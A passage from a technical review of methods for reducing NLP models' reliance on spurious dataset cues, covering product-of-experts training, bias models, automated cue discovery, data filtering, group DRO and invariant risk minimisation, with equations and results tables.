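| Learned-mixin | 84.29 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.00 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 83.97 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.15 |

The product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 5.5 points, less than the simpler reweighting did. Without the penalty, the learned-mixin gained only 1.6 points, although it had been clearly better on the planted cues. Clark and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and suspect that the more complicated methods added to this instability.

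Training with the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs by 45 points but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs by 34. BERT no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it still often couldn't tell the two kinds of pair apart. On the third of HANS that targets the general lexical overlap rule, accuracy across both kinds of pair fell from 72.7% to 67.5%, so all of the overall improvement came from the pairs that target the subsequence and constituent rules.

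The recurrent network improved less than BERT. With the product of experts, its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 53.7% on HANS but fell from 78.7% to 76.6% on MultiNLI. A debiasing method can stop a network from following the overlap rule, but the network still needs to be able to work out the sentence structure.

Clark and colleagues had more success with the learned-mixin on questions about images. In VQA-CP, the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data, such as "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing for "What sport..." questions. Their bias model saw only the type of question. Accuracy was 39.2% with standard training, 39.9% with the product, 48.7% with the learned-mixin, and 52.1% with the learned-mixin plus the penalty.

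On two reading-comprehension tests, the learned-mixin beat the product only with the penalty. In Adversarial SQuAD, each passage contains a misleading sentence that shares many words with the question. The standard model scored 42.5, the product 47.2, and the learned-mixin 42.3 without the penalty and 51.8 with it. The penalty also lowered the score on ordinary passages from 80.4 to 75.9. TriviaQA-CP tests models on questions about locations after training them on other questions. There, the standard model scored 41.2, the product 44.4, and the learned-mixin 41.2 without the penalty and 47.8 with it.

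### Residual fitting

At about the same time, He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same product by a different route in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They added the two models' scores for each label, kept the bias model's scores fixed, and trained the main model to supply what was missing, which is called the residual. If the scores are $s_y$ for the main model and $t_y$ for the bias model, the combined probability is

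$$\hat{p}_y \;\propto\; e^{\,s_y + t_y} = e^{\,s_y}\, e^{\,t_y} \;\propto\; p_y\, b_y$$

so adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities. He and colleagues also split the loss into parts:

$$-\log \hat{p}_y = -\log p_y \;-\; \log b_y \;+\; \log \sum_k p_k\, b_k$$

The first term is the standard loss, and the second doesn't depend on the main model. The third is larger when both models favor the same labels, so it penalizes the main model for agreeing with the bias model.

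In one experiment, researchers trained BERT on MultiNLI with a bias model that used overlap features, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. On the non-entailed pairs in HANS, F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for the lexical overlap rule, from 0.4 to 41.2 for the subsequence rule and from 11.9 to 61.0 for the constituent rule. F1 on the entailed pairs also rose, by 5 to 10 points. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The same method reduced accuracy more in weaker models. DAM's fell from 72.2% to 58.8%.

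He et al. also tried deleting every training example that the bias model got right. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI then fell to 51.7%, and its F1 on the entailed pairs in HANS fell to 10 or below. In the remaining examples, the cues point to the wrong labels. A product of experts keeps the deleted examples in training, which limits how strongly the main model can learn to associate the cues with those wrong labels.

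In another experiment, they wrote a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often it was guaranteed to be correct. When 90% of the labels were guaranteed correct, standard training lost about 20 points on test data with random labels in the same position, while the product of experts lost at most about 5. If the planted label is always correct, the bias model predicts every example correctly with full confidence, so the gradients are zero and the main model learns nothing.

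### Training both models at once

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) trained the bias model and the main model at the same time. The bias model learns from its own loss, and the main model learns from the loss on the product. If the two share a component, such as the network that encodes sentences, the bias model's loss must not update it. Otherwise the component would learn the cues and pass them to the main model.

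Their product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 66.3%, about the same gain as Clark and colleagues got by training in two stages. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 0.3 points. On a fact-checking test that balances the cues in the claims, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3%.

The method can also use several bias models at once, since the product can include any number of probabilities. With a hypothesis-only bias model, BERT improved from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard examples in MultiNLI but didn't improve on HANS. With an overlap bias model, it improved on HANS but hardly at all on the hard examples. With both, it reached 78.6% on the hard examples and 68.0% on HANS.

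By contrast, He and colleagues had found that training BERT with a hypothesis-only bias model raised its F1 on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 7.8 to 79.8. A model that never sees the premise can't detect overlap, so this gain is hard to explain as removal of the overlap cue. It may partly reflect differences between training runs, which are greatest on these pairs.

### Weighting the loss instead of multiplying

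Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' other method, debiased focal loss, keeps the main model's own prediction and multiplies its loss by a weight:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\, \log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives standard training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested. Higher values further reduce the influence of examples that the bias model gets right. With $\gamma = 2$, BERT reached 69.3% on HANS and lost 0.6 points on MultiNLI. With $\gamma = 3$, which was chosen using the test data, the HANS score rose to 72.0%, but MultiNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%.

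Debiased focal loss also improved BERT's accuracy on the hard part of SNLI from 80.5% to 83.0%, compared with 82.2% for the product of experts. The product worked better for InferSent, an older and weaker model. InferSent's accuracy on all of SNLI fell from 84.2% to 73.5% with the focal loss, but only to 80.4% with the product, and its accuracy on the hard part was slightly higher with the product.

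Some later papers call plain reweighting a product of experts. Mathew (2026) does so in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, crediting Clark and colleagues, but the method doesn't multiply the models' probabilities. It gives each example the weight

$$\frac{1}{(\max_k b_k)^{1.5}}$$

apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero. On SNLI, the main model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%.

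The table shows how much these methods differ on the earlier set of 100 examples, 90 of which are contradictions. It gives the weight of each example and the probability of contradiction that the main model would converge to if it could use only the cue. Inverse weighting, which Xiong and colleagues analyze, divides each example's loss by $b_y$.

| Method | Weight of the 90 contradictions | Weight of the other ten | Probability of contradiction |
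|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Mathew's weights | 1.17 | 1.17 | 90% |
| Reweighting, $1 - b_y$ | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Inverse weighting, $1/b_y$ | 1.11 | 20 | 33% |
| Product | – | – | 33% |

Only the product of experts and inverse weighting remove the cue exactly. Simple reweighting leaves some of it in place, and debiased focal loss reverses it. Mathew's weights depend on the bias model's confidence, not on whether it is right, so examples where the cue misleads lose as much influence as those where it works. The cue therefore stays as predictive as before among texts that contain it. The main model may still rely on the cue less overall, because texts without a strong cue get more weight.

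Describing the product of experts as a way to down-weight easy examples causes some of the confusion about it. *UNMASK* describes it this way, although its experiments combine the bias model with the main model. The description is accurate for examples the bias model gets right, but it omits the larger gradients on examples the bias model gets wrong.

### Softening the labels

Both the product and reweighting reduce what the main model can learn from examples with a cue. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) argue in *Mind the Trade-off* that this is why both methods lower in-distribution accuracy. When they added the bias model back to a main model trained with the product, accuracy on MultiNLI returned to normal, but so did the poor performance on HANS.

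Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but makes the main model less certain where a cue is present. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT with standard training. For each training example, they raise the teacher's probabilities $q_k$ to a power that depends on how much probability the bias model gives to the correct label $y$, and rescale:

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{\,1 - b_y}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,1 - b_y}}$$

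A new BERT then learns to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. If the bias model gives the correct label 0.90, the target for that label drops to 0.44, with 0.28 for each of the others. If the bias model gives it 0.05, the target is 0.97. The correct label remains the most likely in both cases, so the new model still learns the right answer from easy examples.

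Averaged over five runs, confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on the MultiNLI development set at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the matched MultiNLI test set. Confidence regularisation also reduced the average mismatch between BERT's confidence and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the product, and it has no setting like $w$ or $\gamma$ to tune.

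Some of the gain doesn't come from the bias model. When Utama and colleagues trained the new BERT on the teacher's unmodified probabilities, it reached 64.4% on HANS.

The method was less effective on Quora Question Pairs, where the cue is that questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. On a test set of question pairs with high word overlap, standard BERT correctly classified only 9.8% of the pairs with different meanings. The product of experts raised this to 49.9%, but accuracy on the pairs with the same meaning fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation kept accuracy on the same-meaning pairs at 91.0% but reached only 19.8% on the different-meaning pairs.

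Lexical overlap is a much stronger cue in the Quora dataset than in MultiNLI. The bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of the Quora training examples, while only 12% of its predictions on MultiNLI were that confident. Softening the targets therefore leaves many of the Quora ones split almost evenly between the labels, and the new model has few clear examples to learn from.

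## Where does the bias model come from, and what if nobody knows the bias?

A product of experts needs a bias model that captures the spurious cues and as little else as possible. When researchers know the cue, they can build such a model by restricting its input. When they don't, they can train a deliberately poor model and treat whatever it learns as the bias, or use a language model to search the data for cues.

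### Building a bias model for a known cue

If the cue is in the hypothesis, a hypothesis-only model can serve as the bias model, because it is trained without the premise. For fact-checking datasets, the equivalent is a model that reads the claim but not the evidence.

Lexical overlap involves both sentences, so hiding one of them doesn't help. For HANS, Clark and colleagues instead reduced each pair to five features and gave only those to a linear classifier:

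1. whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
2. whether every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise
3. the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise
4. the average distance in meaning between each premise word and the closest hypothesis word
5. the largest of those distances

The distances come from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. With these features, the classifier can detect that "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" contain the same words, but not who mentioned whom.

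Clark and colleagues also made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability, because HANS doesn't distinguish between them. They weighted the training examples so that entailed and non-entailed pairs counted equally in total. Otherwise the classifier would have learned that most MultiNLI pairs are not entailed, which has nothing to do with overlap.

The choice of features for the bias model can matter a lot. For Adversarial SQuAD, the bias model scored sentences by how many words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. With this bias model, the product of experts beat standard training by 1.9 points. A second version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the test's misleading sentences never share those with the question, and the gain rose to 4.6 points. The extra improvement came from knowing how the test set was built, and researchers don't have that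 kind of knowledge about a shift they haven't foreseen.

### Why the bias model's confidence matters

The right features aren't enough if the bias model's probabilities are wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the examples where it gives a label 90% probability, that label is correct 90% of the time. In the earlier set of 100 examples that share a cue, 90 are contradictions. The table shows what the main model would learn to predict from the cue alone if the bias model splits the probability it doesn't give to contradiction equally between the other two labels.

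| Bias model's probability of contradiction | Main model's probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| 80% (too cautious) | 53% |
| 90% (correct) | 33% |
| 97% (overconfident) | 12% |

As before, an overconfident bias model reverses the cue. One that is too cautious leaves part of it in place.

Xiong and colleagues proved that such errors weaken debiasing once they pass a threshold. That threshold is lower when the genuine evidence leaves more doubt about the label, since weak evidence is easier to outweigh. Inference data should be vulnerable because annotators often disagree about its labels.

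Xiong and colleagues checked two existing bias models and found both badly calibrated, with predicted probabilities that differed visibly from the actual label frequencies. One used Clark and colleagues' overlap features on MultiNLI, and the other used only the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the bias model's logits by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

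$$b_y = \frac{e^{\,t_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{\,t_k/T}}$$

Here $t_y$ is the logit for label $y$, and $T$ is the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. In the example above, $T = 1.44$ would turn the overconfident 97% into the correct 90%. This changes the model's confidence but never which label is most likely. Xiong and colleagues report that calibrating the bias model consistently improved out-of-distribution accuracy on inference and fact-checking. Correcting overconfidence can also reduce the loss of in-distribution accuracy.

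### Training a poor model on purpose

Sanh and colleagues built a bias model without choosing any features. They trained TinyBERT in the standard way on all of MultiNLI. Its confident mistakes mostly involved negation or high lexical overlap. While sorting these mistakes, they noticed that the model also often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained words like "dull" or "boring", a pattern they had not been looking for.

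They then froze TinyBERT and trained BERT in a product with it. This differs from standard training only where TinyBERT is confident. BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. Adding BERT's own standard loss to the product loss made these changes smaller, with accuracies of 41.4% on the non-entailed pairs, 94.5% on the entailed pairs and 83.3% on MultiNLI. Neither version changed BERT's accuracy by more than a point on the hard part of MultiNLI, which hypothesis-only models get wrong.

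The main model needs examples that the bias model gets wrong, as it did in He and colleagues' experiment with planted labels. The main model's accuracy also dropped when Sanh and colleagues gave 20,000 MultiNLI examples planted labels that were almost always correct.

In their 2020 work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues limited the bias model's training data instead of its size. For MultiNLI, they trained a full-size BERT on 2,000 random examples, about half a percent of the training set. This relies on models learning easy cues before the rest of the task. A full-size BERT trained on everything could learn the correct labels even where the cues mislead, leaving little for the main model to learn. According to the scores Sanh and colleagues quote, the resulting main model got 55.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right and 86.1% of the entailed ones, but only 80.7% on MultiNLI.

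Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a classifier with three labels makes a poor bias model because its probabilities have to sum to one. If a pair has no negation and little overlap, the classifier lowers its probabilities for contradiction and entailment, which raises the one for neutral. It can then be confident that the pair is neutral without any cue for that label, and the main model learns less from that pair than it should.

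Their solution is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. An ordinary TinyBERT first learns the whole task. Its probability $q$ for an example's correct label shows how easy the example is. Each expert is another TinyBERT, and the one for contradiction learns to separate contradictions from all other pairs, with these weights in its loss:

$$\text{contradictions: } q^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{all other pairs: } (1-q)^{\alpha}$$

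On MultiNLI, $\alpha$ was 0.2. An easy contradiction with $q = 0.9$ then has a weight of 0.98, and a hard one with $q = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.63. For pairs with other labels, the weight is 0.63 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.98 at $q = 0.1$. The expert therefore learns more about what makes contradictions easy than about the cues for other labels. A softmax combines the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities, which serve as the bias model in a product of experts.

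The next table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Jeon and colleagues compare. Each cell shows in-distribution accuracy followed by out-of-distribution accuracy. The out-of-distribution tests are HANS; a version of FEVER that balances the cues in the claims; and PAWS, a set of question pairs with high word overlap.

| Bias model | MultiNLI / HANS | FEVER / balanced | Quora / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
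| None (standard training) | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 63.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| Five overlap features | 82.9 / 67.9 | – | – |
| TinyBERT | 83.3 / 67.9 | 84.8 / 65.7 | 88.0 / 46.4 |
| BERT trained on few examples | 81.9 / 66.8 | 85.9 / 65.8 | 86.1 / 56.3 |
| Bias experts | 82.7 / 72.6 | 85.6 / 68.1 | 86.8 / 58.1 |

On HANS, the two simpler weak models do about as well as the hand-built features, and the bias experts do better. Even so, the main model trained with the bias experts gets only 51.8% of the non-entailed pairs right.

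These gains may be hard to reproduce. Alavi also trained BERT on MultiNLI in a product of experts with a weak model, and it reached 59.8% accuracy on HANS, compared with 59.0% for standard training. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 20.0% to 29.3%, but a drop on the entailed pairs offset most of that gain. With a bias model that used hand-built overlap features, HANS accuracy was 69.8%.

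### When the easy evidence is genuine

Methods that use weak models, training on few examples, or bias experts all assume that what a model learns easily is spurious. TinyBERT's mistakes show that this is partly true for MultiNLI, but a small model might also recognize an obvious contradiction for the right reason.

Sentiment is a harder case because opinion words are among the easiest features to learn. Suppose that 80% of reviews containing "dreadful" are negative, as are 80% of those containing "horror", and that the two words are independent given the label. A review with both words is then 94% likely to be negative. A weak model can learn both words equally well, so it also predicts 94%, and the main model ends up at 50%, having learned nothing from "dreadful". If the bias model knew only about "horror", it would predict 80%, and the main model would also predict 80%, the correct prediction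 from "dreadful" alone.

Even a good bias model can waste training data, because the main model learns little from examples that the bias model already gets right. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that makes the main model solve those examples without using the bias, but they suspect that this would require controlling how the model handles each example.

No procedure can identify spurious features from the training data alone. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can fit the same data exactly but imply that different features will stay reliable. Choosing between them requires outside information. Methods that use weak models rely on the assumption that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the genuine evidence. This assumption fails when the cue is just as hard to learn.

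### Having a language model search for cues

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that automatically produces a list of cues people can read and test. The system gives GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and asks it to propose surface patterns. Each proposal includes a one-line program that checks whether an example has the pattern, such as a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

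On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The system ran each program on all 5,000 examples and kept patterns that were clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. It then chose the ten best, scoring each by the strength of the association, how many of the label's examples have the pattern, and how often the pattern predicts the right label.

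The last stage tests whether the classifier uses the pattern, since an association in the data doesn't show that it does. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The pattern's program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A pattern counts as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

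The table lists all ten cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. The change is the average effect of the edits on BERT's probability for that label, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
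| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
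| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The system confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and its conclusions were the same in all three training runs. Nearly all of the cues are versions of lexical overlap, negation and hypothesis length, which researchers had already found by hand. Finding them again is a good check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method could find cues nobody has described, because GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of MultiNLI's artifacts.

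*UNMASK* cites the last cue, which has the highest odds ratio, as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue with a strong association. That conclusion is doubtful because the cue is so rare that the test had only 27 edited pairs. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the cues that passed, so this one might have passed too with more pairs.

The sizes of the confirmed effects are also uncertain. When an example contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so part of a drop may be due to another cue. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 edited inference pairs had not clearly kept their label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". BERT should become less sure of a contradiction after an edit like that. If its predicted probability of contradiction fell by 70 points on one pair in ten, that alone would lower the average by 7 points. The five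 pairs were borderline, so the true distortion is probably smaller.

### The sentiment cues were mostly opinion words

The same procedure chose ten cues each for SST-2 and IMDb. Thirteen of the twenty occurred in enough examples to test, and the system confirmed none of them for BERT. In a single training run, the average drop was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb.

Most of the cues were lists of opinion words, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible" for negative reviews. *UNMASK* treats the null result as a success, since these words express the sentiment and are not spurious. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a negative review still had to read as negative without "terrible". The result shows that BERT does not need particular opinion words when other evidence remains.

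The twenty cues provide little evidence about genre, because none of them names a genre, an actor or a director. The ranking makes such cues unlikely to be chosen. If 70% of the reviews containing "horror" were negative, the word's odds ratio would be about 2.3, while the lowest among the ten IMDb cues is 4.3. Opinion words would fill the list instead, so the system would not test whether BERT relies on "horror".

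### An attempt that missed overlap and negation

Alavi also tried to find MultiNLI's cues automatically, but started from the classifier's mistakes. For each label, Alavi gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B 50 pairs that BERT had classified correctly with high confidence and 50 that it had got wrong or nearly wrong, without saying which were which. The language model listed the differences between the two groups and combined them with word counts into hypotheses about what BERT relied on. Alavi then tested each hypothesis by having the language model rewrite pairs and measuring how BERT's confidence changed.

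Before running the experiment, Alavi registered a prediction that it would turn up lexical overlap or negation, but none of the three runs confirmed either. Nearly all the confirmed hypotheses were about style, such as "Sentence complexity and structure". The only known artifact among them, confirmed in one run, was the word "because" as a sign of a neutral pair.

The language model never proposed overlap, and the word counts couldn't reveal it because they covered each sentence separately. *UNMASK* gave GPT-4o more help by explicitly prompting it for patterns that compare the two inputs, so that search relied on some human knowledge about where to look.

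Negation did appear in the word counts. In one run, "no" occurred in 46% of the contradictions that BERT was confident about and in 4% of the difficult ones. But the language model mostly used this evidence to write hypotheses about style. In one run that produced a negation hypothesis, a filter removed it because it described part of the task itself. In another, the negation hypothesis missed the threshold for significance.

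Alavi later tried a version that used only word counts, and "the hypothesis contains 'no'" was significant in all three runs. That feature then failed a check on the rewrites, because a second model classified 8% to 12% of them as changing the correct label. Four bad rewrites in 50 were enough to fail this check, so *UNMASK*'s five borderline edits in 50 would have failed it too. Negation is hard to edit out cleanly because it is often part of what makes a pair a contradiction.

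Training on rewrites based on the confirmed hypotheses still raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 62.8%. But the same amount of training on rewrites made with all twelve of Alavi's general instructions, without any search for cues, raised it to 64.7%.

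## Can the training data be rebalanced or rewritten instead?

A bias model changes how the main model learns from a dataset with spurious correlations. Another approach is to change the dataset itself by deleting examples, giving some more weight, or adding new ones. If "no" were equally common under all three labels, the word alone would not help a model predict contradiction during standard training.

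### Deleting the easy examples

Deleting the examples where a cue gives the right answer can create a new cue, as Gururangan and colleagues warned in the case of "no". Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", and 80 of them are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. Deleting all 80 contradictions would make the word a sign of the other two labels, whereas deleting 70 would leave 10 hypotheses for each label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing the cues across labels. Deletion also removes useful examples. "Animal" is a cue for entailment, but a pair with "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis also teaches a model that dogs are animals.

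Balancing by hand requires a list of cues. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite that doesn't need one. It deletes whatever a simple classifier finds predictable:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained network to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
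2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Score each example by the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and go back to step 2. Stop when too few examples score above a threshold, or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, then trained RoBERTa on the reduced set. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS, averaged over five runs.

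| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

RoBERTa learned much more from the filtered pairs than from a random sample of the same size. But these scores leave out the entailed pairs, where other debiasing methods often lose accuracy, so the overall gain on HANS may be smaller. Results on other tests were mixed. On Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool models, RoBERTa did better in all three rounds after further training on that set, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first. On questions about who did what to whom, its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9%.

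Le Bras and colleagues also proposed filtered datasets as harder benchmarks. With a stricter threshold, AFLite kept 92,000 training pairs from SNLI, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original benchmark to 62.6% on the filtered one. On MultiNLI it fell from 90.3% to 66.2%. The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on SNLI when trained on 92,000 random pairs.

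These drops overstate how much RoBERTa relied on cues, because AFLite had deleted the examples that classifiers using RoBERTa's own representations got right. When AFLite used representations from ESIM, an older network, instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter probably removed some examples that are easy for good reasons and kept a larger share of those with disputed labels. It also left some artifacts in place, since the accuracy of a RoBERTa given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the one third expected from guessing.

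### Training for the worst group

If researchers know the cue, they can keep all the data and change how much each part counts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of a label with the presence or absence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7%. Standard training averages the loss over all pairs, so a model can do badly on this group and still have a low average loss.

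Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) computes the average loss separately for each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. A small group therefore matters as much as a large one, and training concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. The method requires a group label for each example during training but not at test time.

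The table gives BERT's test accuracy in percent. "To convergence" means that training continued until BERT fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| Training method | All examples | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO barely helped when training ran to convergence. By then, BERT classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero under either objective. The errors on that group appeared only on new examples. If training stops while BERT still makes mistakes on the training set, the objective determines which groups those mistakes fall in. Early stopping did not help the worst group under standard training, so the gain of nearly 12 points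 required both group DRO and early stopping.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. If one group has a hundredth as many examples as another, the amount added to its loss is ten times as large, so training gives it more weight.

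Worst-group accuracy covers only the cue that defines the groups. If the groups combine negation with the three labels, a model could handle negation correctly in all six and still rely on lexical overlap. Researchers can add more cues to the grouping, but each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Six cues and three labels would give 192 groups, many with hardly any examples.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids labelling the groups. It trains a model in the standard way, collects the set $E$ of training examples that this model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on them:

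$$L = \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on example $i$. In the earlier set of 100 examples with a cue, 90 are contradictions. If the first model answers "contradiction" every time, $E$ contains the other ten. With $\lambda = 18$, those ten count as 180 examples, so contradictions make up 90 out of 270, or one third, and the cue no longer predicts the label. With $\lambda = 5$, contradictions still make up 64%, and with $\lambda = 100$ they make up only 8%, so the cue now predicts that the label is not "contradiction". The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how strong the cue is. This method also upweights any mislabelled examples in $E$.

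A third option, last-layer retraining, takes a network that has already had standard training, replaces only its final layer, and trains the new layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. With Sagawa and colleagues' groups, the size of the smallest group would limit a balanced set to 9,126 pairs. That is a small dataset, but the final layer of BERT-base has only about 2,300 weights to learn.

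Retraining the final layer can work only if the earlier layers already represent the genuine evidence. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some neurons eventually learned the genuine pattern while others kept the cue, and a new final layer could ignore the neurons that kept the cue. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks did not use the complex features, so a new final layer might have had little genuine evidence to use.

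### Learning from differences between datasets

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the spurious correlation has different strengths, but it doesn't need a list of cues or groups. The idea is that genuine evidence should predict the label equally well in every environment, so a model should avoid features whose reliability varies.

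The usual version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(s_\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot s_\theta)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $s_\theta$ denotes the model's logits. The factor $w$ multiplies all the logits and is fixed at 1. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

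Suppose there are two labels and two environments of equal size. A genuine feature is right 80% of the time in both environments, while a cue is right 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The cue is therefore also right 80% of the time overall, so a model that uses only the cue and one that uses only the genuine feature have the same best weight, 1.39. Each then has a combined loss of about 1.00 across the two environments, so neither is better by the standard training objective. But the model that uses the cue is too confident where the cue is right 70% of the time and too cautious where it is right 90% of the time. With $\lambda = 100$, its penalty is 3.8, while the model that uses the genuine feature has a penalty of zero.

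Early tests of IRM on language tasks were disappointing. Dranker and colleagues found little benefit on MultiNLI when they used its genres as environments, but better results when they built environments with different amounts of a known bias (summarised in Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*). The weak result with genres is unsurprising, because MultiNLI's artifacts hardly vary between them, which leaves IRM with little to detect.

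Grunenwald and colleagues built environments that do differ. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, what a news article is about, and whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. For each task, they created a cue in three ways:

- **From the label:** they inserted a word such as "pine" or "ash" throughout the text, chosen to match the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.
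- **From a hidden common cause:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **From selection:** they kept mostly examples that fitted a pattern already in the data, such as long descriptions for romances and short ones for thrillers.

They reversed the cue in the test data. The table shows percent accuracy on that data, first for standard training and then for IRM.

| Source of the cue | Helpfulness | News topic | Thriller or romance |
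|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
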